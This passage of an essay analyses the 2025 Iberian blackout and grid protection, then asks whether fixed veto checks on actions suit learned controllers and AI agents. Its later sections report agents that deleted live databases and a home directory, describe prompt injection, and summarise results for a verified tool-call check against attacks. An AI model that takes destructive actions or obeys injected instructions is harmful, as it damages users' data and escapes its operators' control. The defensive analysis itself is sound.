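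Most wind and solar plants made the problem worse because Spanish rules had them operate at a fixed power factor. In this mode, a plant absorbs reactive power in proportion to its output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant producing 100 megawatts absorbs about 20 megavars. If it cuts its output to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10 megavars, even if the voltage is already too high. Starting at 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and the voltage began to climb.

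### Relays and operators with incompatible limits

ENTSO-E's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), identify three major losses of generation within about 20 seconds.

| Time | Event | Total lost in the three major trips |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW trips near Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips in Badajoz | 1,082 MW |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips across five provinces | 2,010 MW |
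| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops and the system collapses | |

Smaller losses just before 12:32:57 bring the total to more than 2,500 megawatts.

The first trip was an ordinary single contingency, in which an overvoltage relay disconnected a transformer delivering 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) reports that the voltage on the transmission side was just under 418 kilovolts before the trip and 424 afterwards, within the 435 that Spanish rules allowed. At that substation, the grid had lost one piece of equipment and stayed within its voltage limit, as N-1 security requires. The second loss came 19 seconds later.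 The last nearby readings that ENTSO-E lists were 430 to 434 kilovolts, still below the limit.

The main difficulty was that the operators' upper voltage limit was nearly the same as the voltage at which relays could disconnect generators. According to Power Magazine, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. This was at most 5 kilovolts above the operating limit of 435, and the first trip alone raised the voltage nearby by 6 kilovolts. In most of Europe the upper operating limit is 420 kilovolts, which would have left a margin of 15 to 20 kilovolts.

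The panel found that some relays lacked even the small margin because their overvoltage settings were below the required thresholds. Some also tripped at once instead of waiting for a brief voltage rise to pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips violated the requirements. Red Eléctrica points out that the thresholds are the minimum a plant must withstand, and that the rules do not require it to disconnect on reaching them.

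The relays near Granada may still have measured a real overvoltage. Many Spanish renewable plants share a substation, often owned by another company, where transformers connect a 220-kilovolt network to the 400-kilovolt grid. These transformers adjust their ratio in steps and are deliberately delayed to prevent constant switching. While the grid was recovering from low voltage, they were probably set to boost the 220-kilovolt side. When the 400-kilovolt side then rose quickly, by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds in some places, the transformers could not adjust in time. The relays could therefore have protected local equipment from dangerous voltage while the voltage at the grid connection was normal. Red Eléctrica and EPRI consider this explanation likely, although high-resolution measurements are missing for many devices.

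EPRI also found that the transmission grid's own protection did not contribute substantially to the cascade. The relays that did belonged mostly to power plants and the substations they shared. The plants' owners had reason to protect their own equipment, but they did not bear the harm that disconnecting it caused to everyone else.

Red Eléctrica counted the failures that day from N-1 up to N-12, and in 2026 it described the incorrect disconnections alone as at least an N-9 event. These trips were related, because each one removed a plant that was absorbing reactive power and so raised the voltage for the others. They therefore differ from nine unrelated failures, which no grid can prepare for. The N-12 count also includes the two oscillations and the generators' poor voltage control, neither of which is the loss of a piece of equipment. It is more useful to describe the event as a single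 shared weakness that one ordinary trip was enough to expose.

### Why load shedding did not stop the collapse

As the grid lost generation, its frequency fell and automatic defences began to disconnect demand. Relays in Spain cut off about 2,000 megawatts of pumps at hydroelectric plants at 49.5 hertz and another 588 megawatts at 49.3 hertz. Starting at 49 hertz, they disconnected industrial and other customers. The panel confirmed that these schemes worked as designed.

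Cutting demand corrects a shortage of generation, but it also tends to raise voltage. Lines that supplied the disconnected customers carry less current, so they absorb less reactive power. In the earlier example, a line whose load falls from 500 megawatts to 250 gains a surplus of 45 megavars. Large motors in pumps and factories also stop absorbing reactive power when they disconnect. The voltage then rises further and more generators trip, which lowers the frequency and triggers the next round of load shedding.

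EPRI says only that load shedding may have worsened the overvoltage. The shedding probably did not decide the outcome, because Spain and Portugal were already falling out of step with the rest of Europe when it started. The same action would have helped Ohio in 2003, when voltage was too low. Whether load shedding is a safe fallback therefore depends on voltage, which under-frequency relays do not measure.

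Another fixed setting worked against the recovery. Operators had put the direct-current link to France into constant-power mode to damp the oscillations. The link kept exporting 1,000 megawatts from a region that was running out of generation until the system collapsed.

According to the panel's simulations, absorbing more reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Spain already had some of the equipment to do this, but at 12:32 only about 58 percent of its shunt reactor capacity was in service. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, and the voltage rose too quickly for them to do so. A simple automatic rule that connected reactors at high voltage would have acted to lower it. EPRI notes that France uses such schemes on roughly half of its comparable equipment.

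The blackout cut off all demand in mainland Spain and Portugal (25,638 and 5,900 megawatts) and affected more than 50 million people. Power took up to 12 hours to return in some areas of Portugal and up to 16 in some areas of Spain. Modern Power Systems reports that Spain was meeting almost half of its demand by 22:00 and 99.95 percent by 07:00 the next day. *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, an encyclopedia article, says that at least seven people in Spain and one in Portugal may have died from related causes such as candle fires and generator fumes.

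Spain has since begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage. The panel recommended an upper operating limit of 420 kilovolts, automatic switching of reactors, checks on generators' protection settings, and defence plans that respond to fast voltage changes. All of these change fixed rules, and none requires a more sophisticated controller.

### Contained failures and false trips

Relays on Spain's borders limited the damage in the same blackout. As the Iberian grid fell out of step, France was sending it up to 3,807 megawatts. Relays that detect a loss of synchronism then opened the alternating-current lines to France, and under-frequency relays at the Moroccan end opened the link to Morocco. This ended any chance of outside support but kept the collapse from spreading. France lost 7 megawatts of demand, according to Power Peak Digest. Both neighbours still had power and could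 help restart Spain's grid, where several attempts to restore local areas from their own power plants failed.

In Sweden in 2022, a fault near a large transformer lasted seven seconds, far longer than protection normally allows. Local automatic voltage controllers switched 35 reactive-power devices in quick succession, and EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse and customer outages. Like relays, these controllers followed fixed rules, but they corrected the voltage instead of disconnecting the equipment where it was measured.

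A single unneeded trip can also start a blackout. On November 9, 1965, a backup relay near Niagara Falls disconnected one of five lines carrying power towards Toronto. The line had no fault, but its load had grown past a setting that engineers had chosen years earlier and not updated. The other four lines could not carry the extra power and tripped within seconds, which sent a surge into New York. About 25 million people in New York and New England lost power for up to 13 hours, according to Kahl and Vasovski. The blackout in Chile on February 25, 2025, which cut power to most of the country's population, also began when protection disconnected a 500-kilovolt link that had no fault.

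Both false trips removed a route that was carrying a large share of a region's power. An N-1 check should cover the loss of one line for any reason. But it protects the grid only if the remaining lines can carry the extra flow without their own relays tripping, so the check must include the relays' trip points as well as the lines' heat limits.

### What case reports leave out

Like the disturbance statistics, these reports cover only events that went badly. They can show how a failure spread, but not how often a grid in the same condition survives. EPRI found that overvoltages had repeatedly disconnected generators and customers in Spain in earlier years, and it describes the voltage problem as most notable in the weeks before the collapse. Those earlier events did not get a report as detailed as the 472-page one on the collapse. Without that evidence, we can't tell whether April 28 was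 an unlucky exception or the likely result of a risk that operators had been taking regularly.

Official records can also omit such warnings. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, explains that the European incident scale counts a high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. Before the Spanish collapse, voltage was above 110 percent of its nominal value for 16 seconds, so the same overvoltage on a day without a blackout would not have been counted.

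Claims about what would have prevented a blackout come from simulations, which depend on data that investigators may not have. The panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish generation and distribution companies, and Bialek says the causes of many of the trips remain unknown. Many of those who supply or interpret the evidence also have a stake in the conclusions. In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and power companies. Red Eléctrica stresses the generators' failures, while EPRI's review, paid for by two large electricity companies, gives more attention to the operators' decisions. The two accounts are compatible, since the grid had both too little voltage control and relays that tripped too early, but they lead to different views about which rule most needed changing.

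One of the panel's recommendations, to investigate every unexpected generator trip during normal operation, is a partial remedy. Operators of a veto layer could similarly investigate each time it blocked an order or let a quantity come close to its limit. They could then find incompatible limits without waiting for a disaster.

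## What operators and regulators let learned systems do

Operators already use learned systems in and around control rooms, mainly to forecast, sort information and give advice. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026), Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company was "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". Dziho's presentation for the regional reliability body Texas RE, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), likewise called AI a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators. In Dziho's diagram of a model in real-time use, an operator reviews each result before a decision. None of the working systems that either source names issues dispatch orders or opens breakers.

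### Forecasts and the limits they feed

ERCOT listed two current uses of machine learning in August 2025. One forecasts battery charge and the demand of large customers who can vary their consumption, and the other looks for anomalies in market prices. Neither produces a dispatch order. If the battery forecast were wrong, the dispatch program would still apply its N-1 limits, and relays would still respond to faults. But N-1 limits guard against the loss of equipment, so they would not reveal that a battery was about to run out.

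Errors in ordinary demand forecasts are easier to correct, because the next dispatch run starts from new measurements, but they can still be expensive. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* reports that Santee Cooper, South Carolina's public utility, plans to use a Google weather model to forecast demand. Its chief financial officer said that a one-degree error can change the power it needs by about 100 megawatts, and that buying emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour. The utility plans to keep human operators responsible for managing risk and to let AI agents carry out some processes autonomously, but it declined to say which ones.

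A learned estimate of a line's rating needs more caution, because the N-1 check uses the rating as its limit. Dziho's examples include dynamic line rating at PGE, an Oregon utility. A dynamic rating changes with conditions such as wind, which cools the metal. If a model set the rating too high, the check would pass insecure dispatches, even if the model had no authority over the generators. Engineers could limit such errors with a fixed cap, for example by rejecting any rating more than 10 percent above the conservative one.

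Learned systems can also make a fixed check more accurate. Overgrown trees made the line ratings wrong in Ohio in 2003. National Grid uses satellite images and machine learning to model the growth of vegetation near its equipment, and the New York Power Authority analyses images from drones. A false alarm from an image classifier costs the utility only an inspection, and a missed tree leaves it no worse off than before, as long as it keeps up its ordinary patrols.

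### Advice in the control room

A system that proposes actions has more influence over the grid. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, describes eGridGPT, a research system from the U.S. government's National Laboratory of the Rockies. It combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation of the grid that uses live measurements. A related tool helps operators deal with alarms, which can arrive at 1,000 an hour. In one example, lines are overloading and the frequency is falling. The tool proposes rerunning the power-flow calculation and then redispatching generators, and the operator answers yes or no to each step.

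The operator can therefore refuse a proposal, but human approval is not a fixed check. Someone with hundreds of unread alarms may approve a plausible proposal without testing it, and in Spain experienced operators accepted a schedule with too little voltage control. In the Idaho National Laboratory report *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) warn that growing use of AI could condition people not to understand the system they run. A proposed redispatch should go through the same contingency analysis as any other, and the operator should see the result before deciding whether to approve it.

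Kroposki's list of future control-room functions includes more automation, especially in emergencies. Automation would help most then because operators have the least time. But an emergency may also put the grid in a state that was rare or absent in the model's training data, so the model is more likely to make a mistake and a hurried operator is less likely to notice it. The U.S. Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

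Emerald AI sells software that reduces a data centre's power consumption when a utility asks, within fixed limits set by both sides. Utility Dive reports that the two agree on the terms beforehand. The utility specifies the largest reduction, the minimum notice, how often it may ask, and how long each reduction may last. The data centre sets floors that protect its critical computing. Emerald AI says that its software does not directly control either side's operations and that utilities keep full authority over dispatch. If the software fails to deliver a reduction, the utility needs another source of power, so the limits protect the data centre better than they protect the grid.

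Much of the other work concerns planning, where there is time to find mistakes. PJM uses HyperQ, a tool made with Google's Tapestry project, to look for deficiencies in applications to connect new power plants. Khan says it frees staff for other tasks. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and MIT are also working on machine learning for connection planning.

### What the rules require

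Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the American electricity sector in 2025 and expected standards to lag behind adoption. They added that many smaller utilities have adopted cloud technology quickly, and probably AI too, because regulators supervise them less closely. These utilities are the least able to test several products or get a supplier to change one.

Older rules still constrain what a learned system can do. Operators must assess the grid every 30 minutes whatever software they use. Kroposki's slides state that NERC's rules on critical infrastructure do not currently allow cloud services, so the laboratory is designing its model to run on the operator's premises. NERC's newer guidance (2026) treats AI as a source of demand. It concerns data centres and other computing loads that have disconnected since 2022 in ways that planning studies did not predict.

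In September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry and ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI systems and their policies for them. It said the extent of AI use in New York utilities was unclear. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. Read literally, that includes a conventional dispatch optimiser. The inventory will be more useful if it records which systems can act without approval and what could stop them.

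Poor records are another obstacle. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A veto layer could log every proposal from a learned controller, the limits in force and the result of each test, which would make that part of the controller's record as easy to check as a relay's. The log would not show why the controller made each proposal.

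The European Union's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. A learned relay would clearly be a safety component. A learned dispatcher probably would be too, because the definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, document and test them, build in logging, and design them so that people can override or stop them. The Act also says that backup and fail-safe plans can make a system robust, and these could include a veto layer. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

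The requirement for human oversight fits advice and dispatch better than protection, which acts too fast for human approval. Oversight of a learned relay would have to mean that engineers could inspect its record, take it out of service and rely on another relay in the meantime. Stewart and colleagues, who rank uses by the harm they could do, reach a similar position. Much of the work on a customer's energy report can be automated, whereas autonomous protection may need a hybrid design with a fallback and conditions for manual control.

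### Why engineers want relays that learn

Solar plants, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that limit their own current. A conventional generator can feed a short circuit with several times its normal current, but an inverter may supply only slightly more than its rated current. This makes it harder for a relay to tell a fault from a heavy load.

Suppose the main grid supplies a feeder whose load can reach 560 amperes, and a fault draws 3,000. Engineers set the overcurrent relay at 600. If the feeder separates from the main grid, local inverters rated at 450 amperes take over. They can supply at most 540, so the relay will never trip. A setting of 500 would work with the inverters but would trip on ordinary load when the main grid was connected, so no single setting works in both conditions.

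FAU's *Coordinated power system protection using machine learning (Netzschutz-KI)*, a German university project that runs until June 2027, is developing protection agents that work directly from current and voltage measurements and coordinate with each other to disconnect only the faulty line. The project is also testing reinforcement learning for the decision to trip. A neural network could use the whole shape of the waveform, which contains far more information than the size of the current.

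The relay in the example could also do without learning. It could store both settings and switch between them according to the position of the breaker that connects the feeder to the main grid. An engineer could check both settings, but a wrong signal from that breaker would select the wrong one. A differential relay could also help, because it can detect a fault that draws no more current than a load. These designs handle conditions that engineers can list in advance. The case for learning is stronger when there are too many combinations of conditions to list or when nobody has a good formula for the fault.

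High-impedance faults are an example of the second kind. When a live wire falls onto a poorly conducting surface, the current may change too little for an overcurrent relay to detect, but the wire can still start a fire or kill someone. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a survey by PSRC, the relaying committee of the engineering society IEEE, describes a 1991 project at a New York utility. Its developers trained a neural network on more than 300 sets of field recordings and combinations of them. In a test with a wire lying on ice, the network's output barely differed from its output during normal operation until the developers added the current's rate of change as an input.

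### Two applications in use

PSRC knew of two applications that had gone beyond research. The first determines when it is safe to reconnect a line. Many faults on overhead lines affect only one of the three phases and soon disappear, so the relay opens that phase, waits and closes it again. While that phase is open, the two live phases can sustain a faint "secondary arc" at the fault. If the breaker closes while the arc is burning, the fault returns and the protection trips the line and leaves it open. Waiting longer is safer but keeps the phase out of service. In one recorded case, detecting the end of the arc could have shortened the wait from 1.2 seconds to 0.5.

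A commercial product detects the arc with a neural network that analyzes the voltage on the open phase. The network in PSRC's illustration has only nine neurons. A logic unit combines the network's result with those of conventional algorithms based on harmonics and voltage angles. The developers trained the network mostly on simulations and added many recordings from customers. PSRC shows three successful examples but gives no error rate.

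The network acts without human approval, but only within narrow limits. If it wrongly indicates that the arc has gone out, and the other algorithms do not outweigh it, the breaker closes onto a fault and ordinary protection trips the line again. The equipment takes extra stress and the line is lost, but the fault is still cleared. A veto layer would need the same arrangement on a larger scale, in which a learned component makes a limited choice and a fixed one can end the consequences if that choice is wrong.

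The second application helps engineers choose settings for distance relays. It simulates faults on the intact grid and after the loss of one element, then uses an evolutionary search to find the settings that score best. A Colombian utility used it after a partial blackout in which a relay had failed to trip. The utility's records gave the wrong length for the line, and conventional settings worked poorly at the corrected length of 6 kilometres. The search found settings that scored 50.2 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for the conventional ones.

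Engineers then found that even with the best-scoring settings, zone 1, which normally trips without delay, would still respond to some faults beyond the end of the line, so the final settings delayed it by 100 milliseconds. The software influenced the relay only through settings that people could inspect before loading them, and the relay itself still followed a fixed rule.

### The case for keeping the last layer fixed

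PSRC supports using machine learning where physical models are weak, but argues against replacing proven methods just because they sometimes fail. It questions whether a network that uses the same measurements as a relay would separate faults from loads any better. If the network relies on abstract patterns with no clear connection to the physics, engineers have little reason to expect those patterns to hold in a new situation. Conventional relays also fail, but their failures are easier to predict and correct.

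A neural network would have few real faults to learn from on any single line. China's State Grid had about 2,000 faults in a year on 620,000 kilometres of high-voltage line, which PSRC converts to one fault a year for every 310 kilometres. At that rate, a 100-kilometre line would have one about every three years. Recordings from other lines provide more examples, but their patterns may not fit the line in question. Simulations can produce any number of faults, but real faults often look different. The neural network may also need retraining when the grid's layout changes, and during a cascade the layout changes within seconds, too quickly for retraining.

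Overall accuracy can hide how often a system misses real problems. Dziho built a small teaching example to identify places on a distribution network at risk of abnormal voltage. It was right in 38 of 45 cases (84 percent), but it missed five of the 21 places at risk (24 percent). It also raised false alarms at two of the 24 normal places.

Even 99.9 percent accuracy would be too low for relays. PSRC estimates that it would cause dozens of misoperations a day across a major grid. Conventional protection misoperates in more than 5 percent of its recorded operations, but that rate isn't comparable because the records leave out the many times a relay correctly does nothing. If 20,000 relays each encountered five disturbances a day that did not call for a trip, such as motors starting or faults on other lines, one error in 1,000 would cause 100 false trips a day. By comparison, all of North America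 had about three misoperations a day in 2024.

FAU's public datasets show how much testing such a standard requires. One contains 9,022 simulated one-second episodes from a 90-kilovolt network, or about two and a half hours. A learned relay that handled all of them correctly could still have an error rate as high as one in 3,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, there would be 33 false trips a day in the example above. The project also plans to count missed faults and false alarms separately, measure the timing of decisions and test neural networks on grids they were not trained on. It has recordings of real disturbances from RTE, but real-time laboratory validation is still a goal.

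Errors would also probably occur together. PSRC notes that adding identical software does not improve reliability, because every copy contains the same flaw. If a manufacturer installed one trained network in thousands of relays, an unfamiliar waveform could make many of them trip at once. Conventional relays can also share a bad setting or design, as they did in Ohio and Spain, but an engineer can search for every relay with a known bad setting. It is much harder to list every waveform that a network will misclassify.

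The strongest reason to keep the last layer fixed is that it can limit the damage when the other layers are wrong. If both the dispatcher and the relays were learned, an unusual grid state could cause both to make mistakes at once. Protection can still include learned components, but this risk affects what they should be allowed to do. A neural network that can only add trips, for example for high-impedance faults, cannot stop a conventional relay from clearing a short circuit. If the network could block trips, it could prevent false trips like those that spread the 2003 blackout, but a mistake could leave a real fault uncleared.

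Limiting the network to extra trips also makes it easier to test. PSRC recommends starting at non-critical locations and continuously comparing the new method with a conventional one. Suppose a utility installed learned relays on 50 lines of 100 kilometres each for two years, with their trip circuits disconnected. At the Chinese fault rate, the lines would have about 32 faults. If the relays missed none, their true miss rate could still be as high as 9 percent. But with five harmless disturbances a day on each line, there would be more than 180,000 chances for a false trip. If the relays made none, their false-trip rate would be below about one in 60,000. The trial could therefore justify letting the network add trips, but not replace the conventional relay.

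## Whether the arrangement carries over to AI outside the grid

Many AI systems outside the grid also act through software that could check their actions first. A language-model agent, for example, carries out a task by making tool calls, which are requests to other programs to send a message, change a booking or delete a file. A fixed program can inspect each call and block any that break its rules, much as an N-1 check could block a dispatch order. How much protection this gives depends on how easily people can undo an action, how far a failure spreads, whether instruments can measure the harm, whether there is a safe fallback and whether anyone is searching for gaps in the rules.

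### Undoing an action

Operators can reverse a redispatch in the next five-minute run, and they can usually close a breaker again soon after it opens. On overhead distribution lines, as many as 80 to 87 percent of faults are transient, such as a lightning strike or a branch that falls clear of the wires. An automatic recloser, a breaker with its own relay, typically waits one to five seconds and closes again. If the fault is still there, the recloser reopens, and after at most four attempts it stays open.

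Even reclosing can do permanent harm. If a wire has fallen on dry grass, each attempt sends current through it and may start a fire. After the 2009 bushfires in Victoria, Australia, a royal commission concluded that utilities must disable reclosing on days of high fire risk.

The damage to a burnt-out transformer is permanent, and restoring power after a blackout does not recover lost work or lives. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives the example of a substation fire that closed Heathrow Airport for a day and led to more than 1,300 cancelled flights. A relay prevents some of this permanent harm by taking an action that is easy to reverse. If it trips a healthy line by mistake, operators can usually reconnect it.

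Refusing an agent's tool call is also easy to reverse, because the agent can submit the call again, but a call that goes through can be harder to reverse. In April 2026, an agent from the coding tool Cursor deleted the entire database of a company called PocketOS. The hosting company, Railway, at first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). It later restored the data, apparently in full. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes a Railway engineer as saying that the agent had called a legacy interface and that Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters such as hardware failures.

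PocketOS got its data back because Railway had prepared for a different kind of accident. Railway then broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The delay works even if no rule can recognise a bad deletion, as long as someone notices it within two days. Companies can also hold payments and outgoing emails if they accept the slowdown, but they can't hold replies in a live conversation.

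The relay is a weaker model for AI agents than the N-1 check. A relay can limit the damage after a fault has begun, but a single deletion or email does its harm at once, so the check has to come before the action. Disconnecting the agent afterwards is still useful when the harm builds up over many calls. For example, a limit of 20 messages a minute would let a malfunctioning agent send 20 bad messages but stop it before it sent 20,000.

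### Containing a failure

A relay isolates a single piece of equipment. Cascades can still cross borders, as they did in 2003 and 2025, but they have to travel over lines, which relays can open.

Copies of an AI model, like identical learned relays, can fail together without being connected. Suppose 10,000 companies each run an agent on the same model, and each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a disastrous mistake on any given day. If the mistakes are independent, about one happens each day, and the affected company can get help. Now suppose the mistakes all have the same trigger, such as a misleading message in popular software, and the trigger appears once in 10,000 days. The average is still one mistake a day, but all 10,000 agents make it on the same day.

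Two incidents involving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 suggest what a shared mistake might look like. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, reports that the model mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. In both cases the model misidentified what it was deleting. But two anecdotes can't show whether this flaw is specific to one model, and agents built on other models, or people, might make the same mistake.

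A fixed rule could have blocked both deletions if it had listed live databases and home directories as protected. But if thousands of companies copied the same rules, they would all share any gap in them, just as a wrong setting can disable several relays. Companies that depend on one model could also apply the idea behind N-1 security by testing whether they could keep operating if that model became unavailable or started giving wrong answers.

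### Measuring the harm

Grid limits are numbers in units that instruments can measure. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) expresses the safety requirements of tasks such as dispatch and voltage control as mathematical constraints based on physics. Some limits on AI agents are just as definite. A program can compare a payment of $600 with a limit of $500, or check whether an order belongs to the customer who wants to return it.

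No instrument measures deception or harmful advice. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the example of misinformation, where a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. A chatbot's developers also can't know whether a user will post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. A check applied only to the answer therefore lacks some of the facts that determine whether the answer does harm.

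When designers cannot measure harm directly, they can measure something related to it. For example, a rule might block every message that mentions a drug dose. This would be easy to verify, but it would also block correct advice and pass the sentence "There is no need to see a doctor." A second language model could judge what the message means, but then the check would be a learned system with its own errors. Relays can also mistake a safe condition for a dangerous one, since a heavy load at low voltage can produce the same reading as a distant fault, but the problem is milder because engineers can calculate when the two will overlap.

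### When refusing is not enough

The grid's fallbacks, such as tripping a line or shedding load, are not always safe, but engineers can define each one in advance and simulate its effects.

Self-driving cars lack such a dependable fallback, because stopping on a motorway is dangerous. Hsu and colleagues describe early prototypes that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead, which avoided a collision without completing the journey.

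When a check blocks an agent's tool call, the records usually stay unchanged, so refusal is often a good fallback. It works less well when the agent is halfway through a task. Suppose a customer asks to change flights. The agent cancels the old booking, and the check then blocks the new one because the fare is above a limit. Both decisions follow the rules, but the customer has no seat and may be unable to get the old one back. The earlier battery example failed in the same way, because the check covered only the next step. The agent should have confirmed the new fare before cancelling, and the check would have to enforce that order.

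Delay can also be harmful in itself. A refused request for an ambulance can't wait for a member of staff the way a refused refund can. In urgent work, falling back to human staff helps only if someone can respond in time.

### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Lightning doesn't depend on how relays are set, so a fault falls into a gap in the settings only by chance. Suppose a check blocks 9,999 of 10,000 kinds of dangerous order. If each kind is equally likely, the check stops 99.99 percent of dangerous orders. But someone who can try every kind will find the one that passes and can then use it every time. Training a controller against a check can similarly lead it to the orders that the check misses.

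*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) demonstrates attacks of this kind, which add errors to a learned grid controller's measurements to mislead it. Many controllers were not robust, even though the attacker was assumed to have little knowledge or capability. A fixed check that read the same false measurements could also approve a dangerous action.

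A language-model agent can be easier to attack than a grid controller because it takes text as input. In a prompt injection, the attacker gives the agent malicious instructions, either directly or in something it will read, such as an email or a web page. An attacker on the grid would have to falsify a measurement to do something similar. A veto layer for agents therefore needs to rely on facts that an attacker cannot supply just by writing them down.

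### Learned control on the grid itself

A learned grid controller is an intermediate case because it works with physical quantities but can fail in ways that conventional grid engineers did not have to consider. *Learning to control in power systems*, a paper from ETH Zurich, takes four safety problems from classifications in AI research and applies them to grid control. It uses case studies in frequency regulation and distribution network control, and proposes measures against each problem.

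A fixed check suits frequency control better than voltage control on a distribution network. A few meters can show whether frequency is within its limits across a whole region, and reserves and load shedding provide a fallback if the controller fails. Voltage varies from house to house, and the network may have few meters to measure it.

Suppose the upper limit is 253 volts and a controller keeps the voltage at the substation at 245. A house at the far end of the line has many solar panels, which raise its voltage to 256. A check that reads only the substation's meter would miss the violation. Engineers could put a meter at the house, or they could lower the substation's limit to 241 volts, which would leave the house at about 252 if the difference stayed the same. The second option is cheaper but could leave other customers with too little voltage when the sun goes down.

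Limits on AI agents can have the same weakness. If an agent may spend up to $500 per payment, it could make 20 payments of $450 and spend $9,000 without breaking the rule. The designers also need a limit on the total and a record of payments that the agent cannot alter.

### Fixed rules on an agent's tool calls

Rules on tool calls are the closest existing counterpart to a veto layer on a grid. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for writing them. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a payment and the amount exceeds a threshold, the software asks the user to confirm the payment.

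*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on an agent's calls that has a mathematical guarantee. Its rules are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. The check allows a call only if some rule permits it, no prohibition applies, all applicable requirements are met and every test runs without error. It refuses the call if necessary data is missing. Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring an agent to look up a booking before cancelling it.

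The check takes its facts from the company's database and its own log, so an injected message stating that the customer has approved a purchase has no effect on the check. A real approval applies to one exact action and expires after one use. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program allows a call only when the written rules allow it. Like the control-theory proofs, theirs holds however badly the model behaves, provided that every important call passes through the check and the facts are correct.

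They tested the check with five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. One benchmark simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and the rules for it took 583 lines of code. A second benchmark, DTap, measures how often attackers can make agents do harm.

| Measure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed records | At least 33 | 0 |
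| Customer-service tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate DTap tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 customer-service runs, or about 2 percent. The check reduced them to zero, but that mostly confirms the proof, so its effect on task completion is more informative. When each refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint, completion fell by 1.8 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. When the agent learned only that the call had not gone through, completion fell by 3.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Explanations also raised the number of refused actions that agents later carried out properly from 34 to 48.

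Software can sometimes correct a refused call. In a later test on recorded refusals, a search program looked for small changes that would satisfy the rules, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. It found a provably acceptable change for 88 of the 252 calls that the check had refused because of a wrong value, usually within a few milliseconds. This resembles a safety filter that changes a controller's action as little as possible. The agents never received these corrections, so their effect on the tasks is unknown.

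The DTap results look much better for safety than for usefulness because the agents could read records but not change them, which stopped many legitimate tasks as well as many attacks. Telecom was an exception. Its legitimate tasks rarely required changes, so completion stayed at about 75 percent while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. This shows that a strict check can block attacks with little loss of usefulness when an agent needs few powers, but not that it would do so for an agent that has to book travel or register patients.

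Some harm never passes through a tool. In customer service and travel, attacks carried out through the agent's written response succeeded 30.2 percent of the time with the check and 41.0 percent without it. In five categories of medical attack, including manipulated diagnoses and ignored allergies, direct attacks still succeeded 21.4 to 37.0 percent of the time.

General-purpose tools are another difficulty. About 13 percent of the calls that the check stopped during DTap attacks used tools whose effects it could not predict, such as operating system commands. Refusing all such calls is safe but would make many coding agents useless. DTap also predates the check, so its attacks were not written to find gaps in these rules, and a determined attacker might do better.

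The proof does not cover mistakes in the rules. A language model drafted them and people corrected them, and an error they missed would be like a wrong relay setting. The facts can also be wrong. In the customer-service tests, a separate language-model call stood in for the customer's confirmation screen, and an audit found that some of the confirmations were incorrect.

### Checking the plan before the first call

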